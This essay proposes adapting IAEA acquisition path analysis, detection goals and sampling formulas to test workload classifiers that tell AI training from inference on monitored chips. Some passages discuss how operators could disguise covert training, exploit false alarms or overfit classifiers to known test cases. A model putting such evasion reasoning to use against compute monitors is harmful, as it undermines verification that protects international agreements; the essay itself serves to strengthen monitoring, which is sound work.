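# Using IAEA Acquisition Path Analysis and Detection Goals to Test AI Workload Classifiers

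## What the IAEA method does and why it might suit AI monitoring

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation that promotes the peaceful use of nuclear energy and checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. To plan those checks, its analysts work out the technically plausible routes by which a state could obtain material for a bomb. They then decide which steps on those routes inspectors must be able to detect, and how reliably and quickly they must do so.

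Some proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) would need a similar check because they would ban training powerful new AI models but allow people to keep using existing ones. Inspectors would have to distinguish training from use on the same chips. Researchers have built programs to do this, called workload classifiers, using measurements such as power draw. It is an open question how to test a classifier against an operator who wants to fool it, and the IAEA's planning method suggests an approach.

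### Safeguards and declarations

Safeguards are the technical measures the IAEA uses to verify that states keep their promises. Most of these promises come from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, in which states without nuclear weapons agree never to make or acquire them. Each of these states concludes a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that sets out what inspectors may check. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines the usual kind of agreement as covering all nuclear material in all of a state's peaceful nuclear activities. Its only purpose is to verify that nobody diverts the material to nuclear explosives. Diversion means taking declared material out of peaceful use.

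A state first declares how much nuclear material it holds and where. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors then measure the material on site, verify the layout of facilities and keep them under surveillance. The IAEA concentrates on uranium and plutonium because obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb. Both are also rare and give off radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track.

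A declaration can list something incorrectly or leave something out. Older safeguards concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Baker recounts that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. The IAEA responded in 1993 with a programme to check declarations for completeness as well as correctness, and in 1997 its board approved a model protocol that gives inspectors more information and wider access.

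Under a comprehensive agreement, the agency now looks for diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared sites, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. For example, an operator can produce plutonium by irradiating undeclared uranium in a declared reactor. This case is the closest to the AI problem because inspectors know about the machine but not the forbidden product.

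In its glossary, the IAEA rules out absolute assurance and refers instead to credible assurance, together with deterrence through the risk of early detection. Detection must be early so that other states have time to respond before a weapon exists. The IAEA calls the level of deterrence essentially unquantifiable, but expects it to rise with the agency's ability to detect violations. Inspectors therefore do not have to account for every gram of nuclear material, but they do have to make a government that is considering a violation expect discovery on any route it might choose, because a strict check on one route deters little if another is open.

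Deciding how much risk of discovery is enough is a political judgment. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes the test-ban talks of early 1963, when Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Each government based its number on how much doubt it was willing to accept, and neither number came from a seismologist.

### Training, inference and FLOP

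Current AI models consist largely of weights, numbers that determine how a model responds to an input. Training sets these weights. The computer runs an example through the model (the forward pass), measures the error, works backwards to find how each weight contributed to it (the backward pass), and adjusts the weights. It repeats this many times. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question. It needs only the forward pass and leaves the weights unchanged.

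The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026). A training step therefore takes roughly three times as much computation as inference on the same data. The extra computation uses energy, which is one of the things an outside observer can measure.

The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives the peak speed of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip, as 312 trillion FLOP per second in a common 16-bit format. At that speed, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take one chip about a hundred years, or a thousand chips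 37 days. Real runs take longer because chips seldom work at their peak.

Governments have already written rules in FLOP. From October 2023 to January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much stricter rules. It would prohibit training above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and allow smaller runs without permission. Scher and colleagues fear that larger runs will lead to systems that humans cannot control. They don't see this danger in today's models, so their draft lets people keep using them.

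A ban on all use of the chips would be much simpler to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) treats completely shutting down a monitored facility by cutting its power as the reliable last resort. Methods that verify what chips are doing are meant to make such a shutdown unnecessary. They also make an agreement easier to accept because permitted work can continue.

Knowing whether a workload is training or inference does not establish whether it is dangerous, though. Daley points out that reasoning models can gain abilities from extra computation during inference, without a new training run, and regards training compute as a warning indicator rather than a measure of capability.

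For an agreement like that of Scher and colleagues, chip monitoring begins with distinguishing inference from training. The nuclear comparison is weakest here, because an inspector can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, while computation leaves no comparable evidence. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical traces that distinguish permitted from prohibited computation, and concludes that verification requires monitoring the computation in real time.

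### What a workload classifier reads and returns

A workload classifier is a program that uses physical or electrical readings to estimate what kind of computation a chip is running. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier takes nine readings a second from counters that Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs) already provide. The readings are processor utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction between the GPU and its host computer. Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on labelled recordings of training, inference and other work. It returns a probability that the chip is training a model, without access to the model, its data or its code.

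Whoever runs the monitor then chooses the probability at which it raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more covert training (training above an agreed limit that the operator hides or passes off as permitted work), but it also raises more false alarms about honest operators.

The operator being monitored owns the chip, so it could falsify the chip's counters. Rahman and Tajdari assume a protected mechanism that prevents this. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, instead use the electric current that feeds the GPU, which a sensor can measure from outside.

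The newest design, from *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), records the current while the GPU runs work its operator has declared, then flags any departure from that record. An alarm indicates undeclared work, which is not necessarily training. Kimpson likens an alarm to an anomaly in IAEA safeguards, a discrepancy that starts an inquiry but does not by itself prove a violation.

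### Why accuracy on honest work is a poor guide

Rahman and Tajdari note that earlier research showed computers can recognise AI workloads when nobody is trying to disguise them. That finding is of little use to an inspector. Their own classifier correctly classified about 98.2 per cent of the workloads in their whole dataset, but only 43 to 87 per cent of the hardest disguised workloads of kinds that were not in its training data.

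The gap arises because accuracy is an average over workloads that the tester picked, while a cheater needs only one that evades detection. Suppose a test collection holds 1,000 recordings, ten of which show a particular disguise. A classifier that misses all ten and gets everything else right scores 99 per cent accuracy, yet it poses no risk to an operator who uses that disguise every time.

Signs that work well on honest customers can also fail against a state. One such sign is size, since large training runs occupy thousands of chips for many days. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge it unlikely to work between states, because the state is the only customer and can split a large job into small, innocent-looking ones.

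Kimpson and colleagues describe the difficulty more generally. Most studies of power draw start from a known workload and describe the signal it produces, but an inspector has to infer the workload from the signal, and very different workloads can produce the same power trace.

Recent studies address this by adding disguised training to their tests. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded four kinds alongside honest workloads, and Kimpson tried five evasion strategies, none of which adapted to the detector. But a list of disguises that researchers happened to think of doesn't show which of a cheater's options remain untested, or whether the tested ones would be useful for a training run large enough to be forbidden.

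### Starting from the cheater's options

The IAEA decides what it must detect before it chooses inspections and instruments. In acquisition path analysis, it identifies the plausible sequences of steps a state could take to obtain enough nuclear material for one bomb, without judging whether the state intends to take them. The agency uses these paths to set technical objectives, which specify the steps that inspectors must be able to detect. It then sets performance targets for how well inspectors must detect them, such as the probability of detecting the diversion of a given amount of material within a given time.

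In AI monitoring, diversion would mean using declared chips for training that an agreement forbids. The tester would first list the routes by which an operator could complete such a run while appearing to do permitted work. For each route, the tester would specify how large a run must be detected, how soon, and with what probability, then derive test cases from those requirements. Matching tests to routes would reveal any route without a test, and reporting results by route would prevent an average from hiding a failure. It also helps that the method leaves out intentions, because rival states are more likely to agree on what is technically possible than on who is likely to cheat.

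Daley makes much the same demands, drawing on the history of arms control. He asks how large an undeclared run a regime must detect, with what probability and how quickly. He also wants the parties to agree beforehand on the threat models (descriptions of what a cheater can do) on which tests are based.

A serious objection is that any list of software disguises will go out of date faster than the IAEA's list of routes to a bomb. Those routes pass through industrial processes that change slowly and that specialists know well, whereas a new disguise may take an operator a few weeks to program. An incomplete list still helps, because its users can see that it is incomplete and revise it. But even if a classifier passed on every entry, that would not show that no other route exists.

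### What others have already borrowed

The method has been adapted to a new setting once before, but only as a proposal. *Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Allen, Dreicer and colleagues, 2015) suggested using it to verify limits on the arsenals of states that already have nuclear weapons. The team came from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, the Atomic Weapons Establishment in Britain and the Jülich research centre in Germany. They would model a network of "cheating pathways", set detection probabilities for its parts, and look for measures that achieve them.

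A working group tried the idea in November 2014 at the European Commission's research centre in Ispra, Italy. In the exercise, two imaginary states had capped their arsenals and agreed to deploy no more than 500 warheads each. In one pathway, a state reached 660 deployed warheads by loading declared reserve warheads onto declared reserve aircraft. The treaty allowed both in reserve, but combining them broke it. Similarly, declared chips and ordinary AI software could each be allowed under an agreement but break it when used together.

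Three points in the paper by Allen and colleagues apply directly to AI. First, they had no agreed equivalent of the IAEA's significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. A few warheads over a limit of 500 might threaten nobody, but even one extra might point to cheating on a larger scale, so they suggested that detection and strategic stability might need separate amounts. Second, they warned that much of what would look suspicious elsewhere is routine in a state with a weapons industry, and that permitted activity can mask forbidden activity. But third, they found that the analysis could show where verification was most needed and so supply design requirements for technology that did not yet exist. Workload classifiers currently lack such requirements.

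Within AI governance, most borrowing from the IAEA has concerned its institutions and instruments. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, holds up its inspections, remote surveillance and material accounts as a model for controlling computing power. The most detailed comparison is by Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, who matches 24 of the agency's verification tools with possible AI counterparts and rates how feasible each would be. The article discusses three:

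| IAEA tool | Proposed AI counterpart | Feasibility, according to Krawec |
|---|---|---|
| Database of open-source information | Public database of news, research and company announcements about AI | High |
| Voluntary reporting scheme | Extra disclosures by AI developers, such as compute summaries | Medium |
| Itemised inventory of nuclear material | Confidential list of the hardware in a data centre | Low, for want of a body to require it |

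The full set of 24 is in an appendix that the conference proceedings do not print with the article, and the article never mentions acquisition path analysis. The three examples are all ways of gathering information, whereas path analysis determines what information inspectors need.

Other work is closer to the logic of the IAEA method. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into confirming that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, much as the IAEA separates the correctness of a declaration from its completeness. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the ways of breaking an agreement into three problems: monitored chips that escape control, new chips that never come under it, and existing chips that stay hidden. A workload classifier helps only with the first problem. Their scheme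 closely resembles a list of acquisition paths, but it stays at the policy level and does not specify what a classifier should be able to detect.

A search of the literature up to December 2026 found no work that turns the full IAEA sequence (the list of routes, the amount, the deadline and the detection probability) into tests for workload classifiers. There are published sources on both the IAEA method and workload classifiers, but the connection between them is a new and untested proposal.

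## How the IAEA lists the routes to a weapon

In every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA looks for the same three kinds of violation, from diversion at declared sites to undeclared activities elsewhere. It calls detecting them its generic objectives. These objectives are too general to plan an inspection with, so the IAEA uses acquisition path analysis to work out what to look for in a particular country and where to look.

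According to *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (IAEA, 2013), analysts rank the paths they find, set and rank technical objectives for each one, and choose safeguards measures, such as inspections or environmental samples, to meet those objectives.

### From a country's industry to a list of paths

The work begins with the state's nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of industrial processes that turns uranium ore into reactor fuel and deals with the fuel after use. According to Nakao (2014), in *Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity*, the group of IAEA staff who evaluate each state carry out the analysis together, using all the relevant information the agency holds. Much of this information comes from the state's declarations and from inspections. *The potential of open source information in supporting Acquisition Pathway Analysis*,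 by Renda, Kim and colleagues, describes how satellite images, scientific papers and trade records can fill gaps in this information, especially about undeclared activities.

Analysts compare what they know about the country with the IAEA's Physical Model, a collection of documents on the technical ways to make weapon-usable material and the signs of each. The agency grades these signs as strong, medium or weak, as Renda and colleagues explain. A strong sign appears whenever the activity takes place and never otherwise. A medium sign always accompanies the activity but can have other causes. A weak sign may be connected with the activity but doesn't establish that it is taking place. By this standard, a chip's power trace cannot be a strong sign of training because very different workloads can produce the same trace, as Kimpson and colleagues noted.

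The IAEA recognises five types of step from which a state could build a path:

- producing raw uranium or thorium at home, before it is pure enough for full safeguards to apply
- diverting declared material from a declared site or during transport
- producing or processing undeclared material at a declared facility, which the IAEA calls misuse
- producing or processing material at an undeclared facility
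- importing material without declaring it.

A complete path gives the state one significant quantity of nuclear material in metal form. The IAEA counts a path as technically plausible if the state has the technical means to complete it within five years, and excludes slower paths from the analysis.

The five-year limit is a weak point because analysts have to estimate how fast a state could build something it does not yet have. Renda and colleagues cite an academic study of American intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes, in which estimates could be wrong by about five years. A capability that analysts judge to be five years away may therefore already exist. A determined government can also speed up the work, as in the Manhattan Project, which Renda and colleagues say compressed nearly two decades of peacetime work into less than half that time. Estimates are more reliable for diversion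 and misuse, which involve plants that inspectors already know, than for secret plants, where almost everything can vary.

Inspectors know which chips are at a monitored site, but the operator can rewrite the software at will. Anyone testing a workload classifier should therefore list even the disguises that look too difficult today.

### A worked path

*Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (IAEA, 2014) works through the case of a state with two declared facilities, a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. A conversion plant changes uranium from one chemical form to another, for example to prepare it for making fuel. If the state puts pieces of uranium, called targets, into the reactor, neutrons turn some of the uranium into plutonium. The state must then separate the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing.

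| Step | Declared or undeclared | Technical objective | Generic objective it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take uranium from the conversion plant | Declared material at a declared plant | Detect the diversion of declared uranium | Detect diversion |
| Make the uranium into targets | Undeclared activity at an undeclared facility | Detect undeclared target manufacture | Detect undeclared material or activities |
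| Irradiate the targets | Undeclared activity in a declared reactor | Detect misuse of the reactor | Detect undeclared production at declared sites |
| Separate the plutonium | Undeclared activity | Detect undeclared reprocessing | Detect undeclared material or activities |

Inspectors see only some steps on the path. They visit the conversion plant and the reactor, but neither visit will show them the workshop where the state makes the targets. The state must complete every step undetected, however, because inspectors have grounds to investigate if they detect any one of them.

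This example stops at separated plutonium. In an example from the IAEA's glossary, the path goes one step further, and the state converts the plutonium to metal at an undeclared location.

The agency then matches measures to objectives. Its example is a path that starts from spent reactor fuel. To detect diversion of the fuel, inspectors visit the reactors and check the nuclear material accounts. To detect reprocessing in a declared hot cell (a shielded room for handling highly radioactive material), they inspect the cell and verify its design. To detect secret conversion of plutonium to metal, analysts study open sources, and inspectors visit further sites if the state's agreements allow it. The IAEA identifies more than one measure for each objective where possible, so that it can compare their costs and stay flexible. *Developing a State-Level Safeguards Approach* (Renis, Radecki and Morizot,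 2016) adds performance targets as the last element.

In these terms, a workload classifier is a measure, and the objective is to detect the use of declared chips for forbidden training. Inspections or checks of the operator's records could also serve that objective. A classifier that misses one kind of disguise can therefore still be useful if another measure detects that disguise. But testers can only tell whether a gap is dangerous if they know what the classifier is supposed to contribute.

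### Why the analysis leaves out intentions

The IAEA's principles require safeguards to be technically based and to treat states without discrimination, so its analysts do not ask whether a state wants a bomb. The agency considers differences between states, including their fuel cycles, their technical skills and how well they cooperate with inspectors. But it says it assesses these factors objectively, leaves politics out and does not use them to grade states. Two states with the same facilities and skills should therefore end up with similar lists of paths, even if one has much worse relations with its neighbours.

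A list based on capability also stays valid for longer than one based on intentions, because a government can change its mind, or be replaced, much faster than it can build a reprocessing plant. Although the list leaves out intentions, the IAEA still follows up anomalies and inconsistencies that could be evidence of cheating, wherever they arise.

Because the analysis disregards motives, its results can differ from what a state will actually do. Renda and colleagues quote research which found that engineering estimates of how long a state needs to build its first nuclear device tend to be wrong, because motives and institutional obstacles often matter more than engineering. A tester who disregards motives will probably include some routes that no operator would choose. That wastes some effort, but it is a smaller mistake than leaving out a route because nobody expected an operator to take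 it.

### Analysing a single facility

Acquisition path analysis covers a whole country because a comprehensive agreement covers all the nuclear material in the country's peaceful activities. Under narrower agreements, the IAEA safeguards only specified items in three states, and only facilities selected from those the state has offered in the five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. For these states the IAEA uses diversion path analysis, which examines how a state could remove material from a safeguarded facility or misuse the facility, and how it might hide the removal. Analysts do not trace what the state could do with the material elsewhere.

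For a research reactor, the IAEA gives four such paths. The state could remove fresh fuel, fuel from the reactor core or spent fuel, or it could irradiate undeclared targets to make plutonium. Irradiation is a complete path in this analysis, though it was only one step in the country-wide example. For an enrichment plant, which raises the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, the state could remove the natural uranium going in, the enriched product, the depleted uranium left over, or gas from the process. The IAEA sets a separate detection objective for each path.

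Diversion path analysis is the closer model for testing a workload classifier, because a classifier uses data only from chips that inspectors already monitor. A full acquisition path analysis for AI would also have to include the new and hidden chips that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, and assign other measures to them. Otherwise, good results on the classifier's tests could make the agreement as a whole look more effective than it is.

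### How a state might conceal a step

Concealment methods are actions a state takes along an acquisition path to make detection less likely. They may begin before the state removes any material and continue long afterwards. The IAEA gives six examples in its glossary.

A state can tamper with the agency's seals and cameras, or interfere with its accounting work. It can falsify records by overstating how much material a facility shipped or discarded, by understating how much it received or produced, or by giving false operating data. At plants that handle material in bulk, such as powders or liquids, it can hide a loss among the discrepancies that occur even when no material has been diverted. Measured stocks seldom match the books exactly, and the sender and receiver of a shipment may measure slightly different amounts.

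A state can also borrow material from another facility to fill the gap while inspectors are present. It can replace what it took with something less valuable, such as a dummy fuel assembly. Or it can obstruct the inspectors' access so they are less likely to notice that anything is missing.

Each of these methods defeats some measures but not others. A simple count will not detect a dummy assembly, but a radiation measurement may. Borrowed material can fool inspectors unless they visit both facilities at once. Inspectors therefore need to consider a path together with the ways of hiding it, because good concealment may defeat a measure that would otherwise detect the diversion.

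The same is true of workload classifiers, though not every concealment method is a fair test of them. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator cannot falsify the chip's counters, so preventing tampering is the responsibility of whoever builds the protected hardware. But if a classifier regularly raises false alarms about honest work, an operator can explain away a true alarm as another false one, much as a state can hide a loss among ordinary discrepancies.

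### From declared facilities to whole countries

The IAEA was already using path analysis in the 1980s, but only for individual facilities. Its staff worked out how a state could misuse each type of facility or divert material from it, and how long the state would need to turn the material into a usable form. They used the results to write the Safeguards Criteria, which set out what inspectors should do at each type of facility, how often and how thoroughly.

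Larrimore describes the origin of the Criteria in *IAEA Safeguards Evolution Retrospective*. Jon Jennekens, who took over the safeguards department in 1987, wanted inspectors to work more consistently around the world. He appointed Dimitri Perricos to head the drafting, with Larrimore as technical secretary. The drafting took three years, and the IAEA formally adopted the Criteria in 1991.

The Criteria were based on the cautious assumption that any state might be able to turn diverted material into a bomb. This made it easy to treat states alike, but it also meant the IAEA gave little thought to what a particular state might be doing outside its declared facilities.

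Iraq exposed the problem in the same year. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) recounts that before 1991, inspectors went twice a year to the Tuwaitha research centre, where Iraq had declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. Those areas took up little more than a quarter of the site. In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to declare all its weapon-usable nuclear material and related facilities, and asked the IAEA to inspect them.

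Perricos, who had headed the Criteria project, led the first inspection in May. At Tarmiya, a site where Iraq said it made transformers, his team noticed that the electricity supply was far too large for that purpose. After further inspections and new intelligence, the agency identified Tarmiya as a uranium enrichment plant. In July, Iraq declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium it had never reported and six grams of plutonium it had produced secretly.

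Iraq's Tarmiya plant used large electromagnets to separate uranium isotopes, a method the United States had abandoned in the 1940s for a better one. Thorne objects to calling the method obsolete, because modern computers and magnets had improved it and Iraq did not need it to be economical. He concludes that people trying to stop proliferation should not rule out any possibility. Similarly, a tester should not dismiss a way of disguising a workload because it wastes computing power, since a government that badly wants a forbidden model may accept the waste.

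After Iraq, the IAEA gradually extended path analysis from single facilities to whole countries. In 2001 it began to use state-level approaches, which are safeguards plans tailored to individual states. Even in states with such plans, the Criteria at first remained the main basis for work at declared facilities. The agency's governing board discussed the new approach in September 2013, and several member states asked for clarification. The IAEA held six technical meetings with them before it published the fuller account that contains the conversion-plant example.

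The agency was using such plans in 53 states in 2014. By the end of 2019, according to the IAEA (2020), it had developed them for 131 states, which held 97 per cent of the safeguarded nuclear material in countries with comprehensive agreements. The 2014 account is still current, and the IAEA (2026) cites it in a report on Iran.

### When a test becomes a checklist

The IAEA later identified another fault in the Safeguards Criteria. Its staff had derived each inspection activity from a detection objective, but they listed only the activities. The agency found that safeguards work therefore concentrated more on completing the activities than on achieving the objectives. State-level approaches spell out the objectives, and the agency contrasts them with carrying out a list of activities "mechanistically".

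This fault alone does not explain the failure in Iraq, because a list confined to declared facilities would have missed Tarmiya even with an objective written beside every activity. People who design classifier tests need to avoid both leaving an important route off the list and working through a good list without asking whether the results still mean anything.

Larrimore defends the Criteria against the charge that they were rigid and over-prescriptive. He thinks they suited states that intended to keep their promises, but were not enough for Iraq, North Korea and Iran. The IAEA still uses them in some states. A fixed list lets everyone know in advance what inspectors will do and check afterwards whether they did it. When the IAEA moved towards objectives, it assured member states that it would follow uniform procedures and impose no new obligations. Rival states in an AI agreement might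 want a fixed set of classifier tests for the same reasons.

However, a workload classifier matters most when the operator does not intend to comply, and Larrimore found the Criteria insufficient in that case. A fixed set of tests also has a weakness that a list of inspections lacks, because developers who know the test cases can train a classifier to recognise those particular recordings. The classifier may then pass every test but miss a slightly different disguise on the same route.

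One remedy is to record, beside each test case, the path and step it represents and the technical objective it serves. When a case becomes too familiar, testers can replace it with a new one that serves the same objective. The IAEA currently evaluates its own work against technical objectives in a similar way. It considers whether the planned activities meet the objectives, whether inspectors carried out all of those activities, and whether the quality of their work was sufficient to achieve the objectives to the planned level.

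## How the IAEA sets an amount, a deadline and a detection probability

A technical objective such as detecting the diversion of declared uranium does not specify how often or how thoroughly inspectors should check. They could count the containers once a year or measure every container each week. To choose, they need to know how much material must be missing to matter, how soon they must detect the loss, and what risk of not detecting it they can accept.

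The standard safeguards agreement refers to timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" and to deterrence through "the risk of early detection", but gives no figures for either. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005), a standing advisory group of technical experts spent several years turning these phrases into numbers for the IAEA. In 1977, the group recommended values for an amount, a detection time, a detection probability and a false alarm probability (the chance that a test signals a violation when none has occurred). It called them provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not requirements, and the IAEA accepted them on those terms.

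### Significant quantities

The IAEA currently uses these values for the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out a bomb:

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium (with less than 80 per cent plutonium-238) | 8 kg |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg |
| High-enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235, or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium |
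| Thorium | 20 tonnes |

The values allow for material that a state would unavoidably lose while converting it and making the parts. They are not critical masses, which are the smallest amounts that can sustain a chain reaction.

For enriched uranium, the IAEA counts only the isotope uranium-235. At a plant that makes reactor fuel with 3 per cent uranium-235, a significant quantity is therefore 2,500 kg of uranium. A state that took this material would still have to enrich it further before making a bomb.

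### Conversion times and deadlines

The deadline depends on the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the diverted material into the metal components of a nuclear explosive. The IAEA makes the pessimistic assumption that the state has already built every plant it needs and tested the processes, for example by making dummy components from a substitute material. It also assumes that the non-nuclear parts of the weapon are finished and tested. The estimate excludes the time needed to transport the material to the plant and to assemble the weapon.

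The Safeguards Criteria, the IAEA's uniform inspection rules from 1991, set a timeliness goal for each category of material. The goal is the time within which inspectors should detect an abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity in one action. The goals are shortest for direct-use material, which a state can make into weapon components without enriching it further or irradiating it in a reactor.

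| Diverted material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, high-enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds, mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235, or thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

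These goals influence how often inspectors visit. A store of separated plutonium needs a check about once a month, while a store of natural uranium needs one about once a year. According to the 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary, which Cochran quotes, the agency may accept longer deadlines in a state where it has concluded that there is no undeclared nuclear material or activity.

A state can also take many small amounts that add up to a significant quantity, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion. Inspectors look for this over a material balance period, the time between two full stocktakings. The Criteria therefore give each facility a goal with two components. The timeliness component covers abrupt diversion during the year, and the quantity component covers the loss of a significant quantity over the whole balance period, whether the state took it all at once or gradually.

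### Fixed probabilities and state-specific targets

The Safeguards Criteria also specify three detection probabilities: 20 per cent (low), 50 per cent (medium) and 90 per cent (high). Which one applies depends on the type of material and on whether inspectors are verifying a full inventory, checking a transfer or looking for an abrupt diversion between stocktakings. Direct-use material gets the higher probabilities.

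A 20 per cent chance of detection may still deter a state, because a state that leaves a gap in its stocks faces that chance at every visit. If inspectors draw a fresh random sample each time, six visits give a 74 per cent chance of finding the gap, though the deadline may have passed by then.

The IAEA's current plans for individual states use performance targets instead. A target can require a certain probability of detection within a certain period, but the agency's glossary gives no standard figure for either. According to the IAEA's 2014 account, analysts decide how often and how thoroughly to inspect by prioritizing objectives. They consider what the state is technically able to do, how close the material is to weapon-usable form, how many paths each objective covers and how effectively the agency can address it. The plans are internal, so outsiders cannot look up the targets.

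The older numbers are still in use, however. According to the 2014 account, activities based on the Criteria remain the primary way to meet objectives at declared facilities in states for which the IAEA has not yet concluded that all nuclear material remains in peaceful activities. The 2022 glossary still lists 20, 50 and 90 per cent as common levels for calculating sample sizes. The fixed deadlines and the three fixed probabilities are part of the Criteria, and a state-specific target may use the same figures but does not have to.

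The move to state-specific targets has also left technical work to do. An IAEA research plan (2018) listed 15 top-priority capabilities, including the ability to work out how often and how thoroughly to inspect in order to meet a performance target.

### How many containers to check

Once inspectors have an amount and a probability, they can calculate how many items to examine. Suppose a store holds N containers, each with the same amount x of nuclear material. A state that wants to take an amount M must remove material from at least D containers, where D is M divided by x, rounded up. Inspectors pick n containers at random. If they accept a probability β of missing the diversion, the detection probability they want is 1 − β.

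For now, suppose that inspectors always notice when material is missing from a container they examine. They then miss the diversion only if all D of the affected containers are outside their sample. The sample contains a share n/N of the store, so the chance that any particular container is outside it is 1 − n/N. If we treat the D containers as independent of one another, the chance that all of them are outside it is:

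β = (1 − n/N)^D

Taking the Dth root of both sides and solving for n gives the IAEA's formula, with the result rounded up to a whole number:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

The containers are not quite independent, because inspectors never pick the same one twice. If one affected container is left out of the sample, the next is slightly more likely to be included. The true chance of missing every affected container is therefore a little lower than β, and the formula gives slightly more checks than necessary.

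If a store holds 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, a state must empty at least four to obtain 8 kg, so D is 4.

| Detection probability | β | Containers to check |
|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 0.1 | 88 |
| 50 per cent | 0.5 | 32 |
| 20 per cent | 0.8 | 11 |

Raising the detection probability from 50 to 90 per cent almost triples the number of containers inspectors must check. A larger store also needs more checks, because the state still has to empty only four containers. At a 90 per cent detection probability, inspectors must check about 44 per cent of the containers, whether the store holds 200 or 2,000.

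### Large and small defects

The state could also obtain 8 kg by taking 0.1 kg from each of 80 containers instead of emptying four. D would then be 80, and inspectors would need to pick only six containers for a 90 per cent chance of including at least one with material missing. But each of these containers would still hold 1.9 kg of its declared 2 kg, and a rough measurement would not reveal the difference.

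The IAEA calls a significant difference between the declared and measured amounts a defect, and distinguishes three sizes. In a gross defect, all or most of the material is missing. In a partial defect, some fraction remains, and in a bias defect, only a small fraction is missing. In the example, they compare as follows:

| Defect | Taken from each container | Containers affected | Sample for a 90 per cent chance of including one | Measurement needed |
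|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | 2 kg | 4 | 88 | Rough |
| Partial | 1 kg | 8 | 51 | Fairly precise |
| Bias | 0.1 kg | 80 | 6 | Very precise |

The IAEA's detection probability combines two probabilities. Selection probability is the chance that inspectors examine something that bears evidence of the violation, such as a container with a defect. Identification probability is the chance that they then recognise that evidence from their measurements. With a workload classifier, selection would mean taking readings from the right chips while they train a model, and identification would mean recognising the training in those readings.

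Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, set out how the agency calculates identification. Every instrument has a relative standard deviation, δ, which is the typical size of its random error as a share of the amount measured. Inspectors report a defect when the reading is more than three standard deviations below the declared amount. An honest container triggers this rule only about once in 740 measurements. If the state has taken a fraction f of the contents, the identification probability is:

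1 − Φ((3δ − f) / ((1 − f)δ))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean. In the example, the state takes 5 per cent of each container, leaving 1.9 kg, so f is 0.05. If the instrument has a standard deviation of 1 per cent, inspectors report any reading below 1.94 kg and recognise such a container about 98 per cent of the time. If the standard deviation is 5 per cent, they report readings below 1.7 kg and recognise it less than 2 per cent of the time. Inspectors choose the six containers in the same way in both cases, but the detection probability over the sample is about 95 per cent with the first instrument and about 4 per cent with the second.

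Precise measurements take time and money, so inspectors divide their sample among as many as three methods. In an example by Bevill and colleagues, inspectors at an enrichment plant check 44 of 500 cylinders of enriched uranium. They measure 25 with an instrument with a standard deviation of 15 per cent, 12 with one of 2 per cent and seven with one of 0.1 per cent.

Inspectors do not know how many containers a state would take material from. The IAEA therefore calculates the detection probability for many possible numbers of containers and reports the lowest result. In effect, it assumes that the state knows the inspection plan and takes the amount per container that gives it the best chance of avoiding detection.

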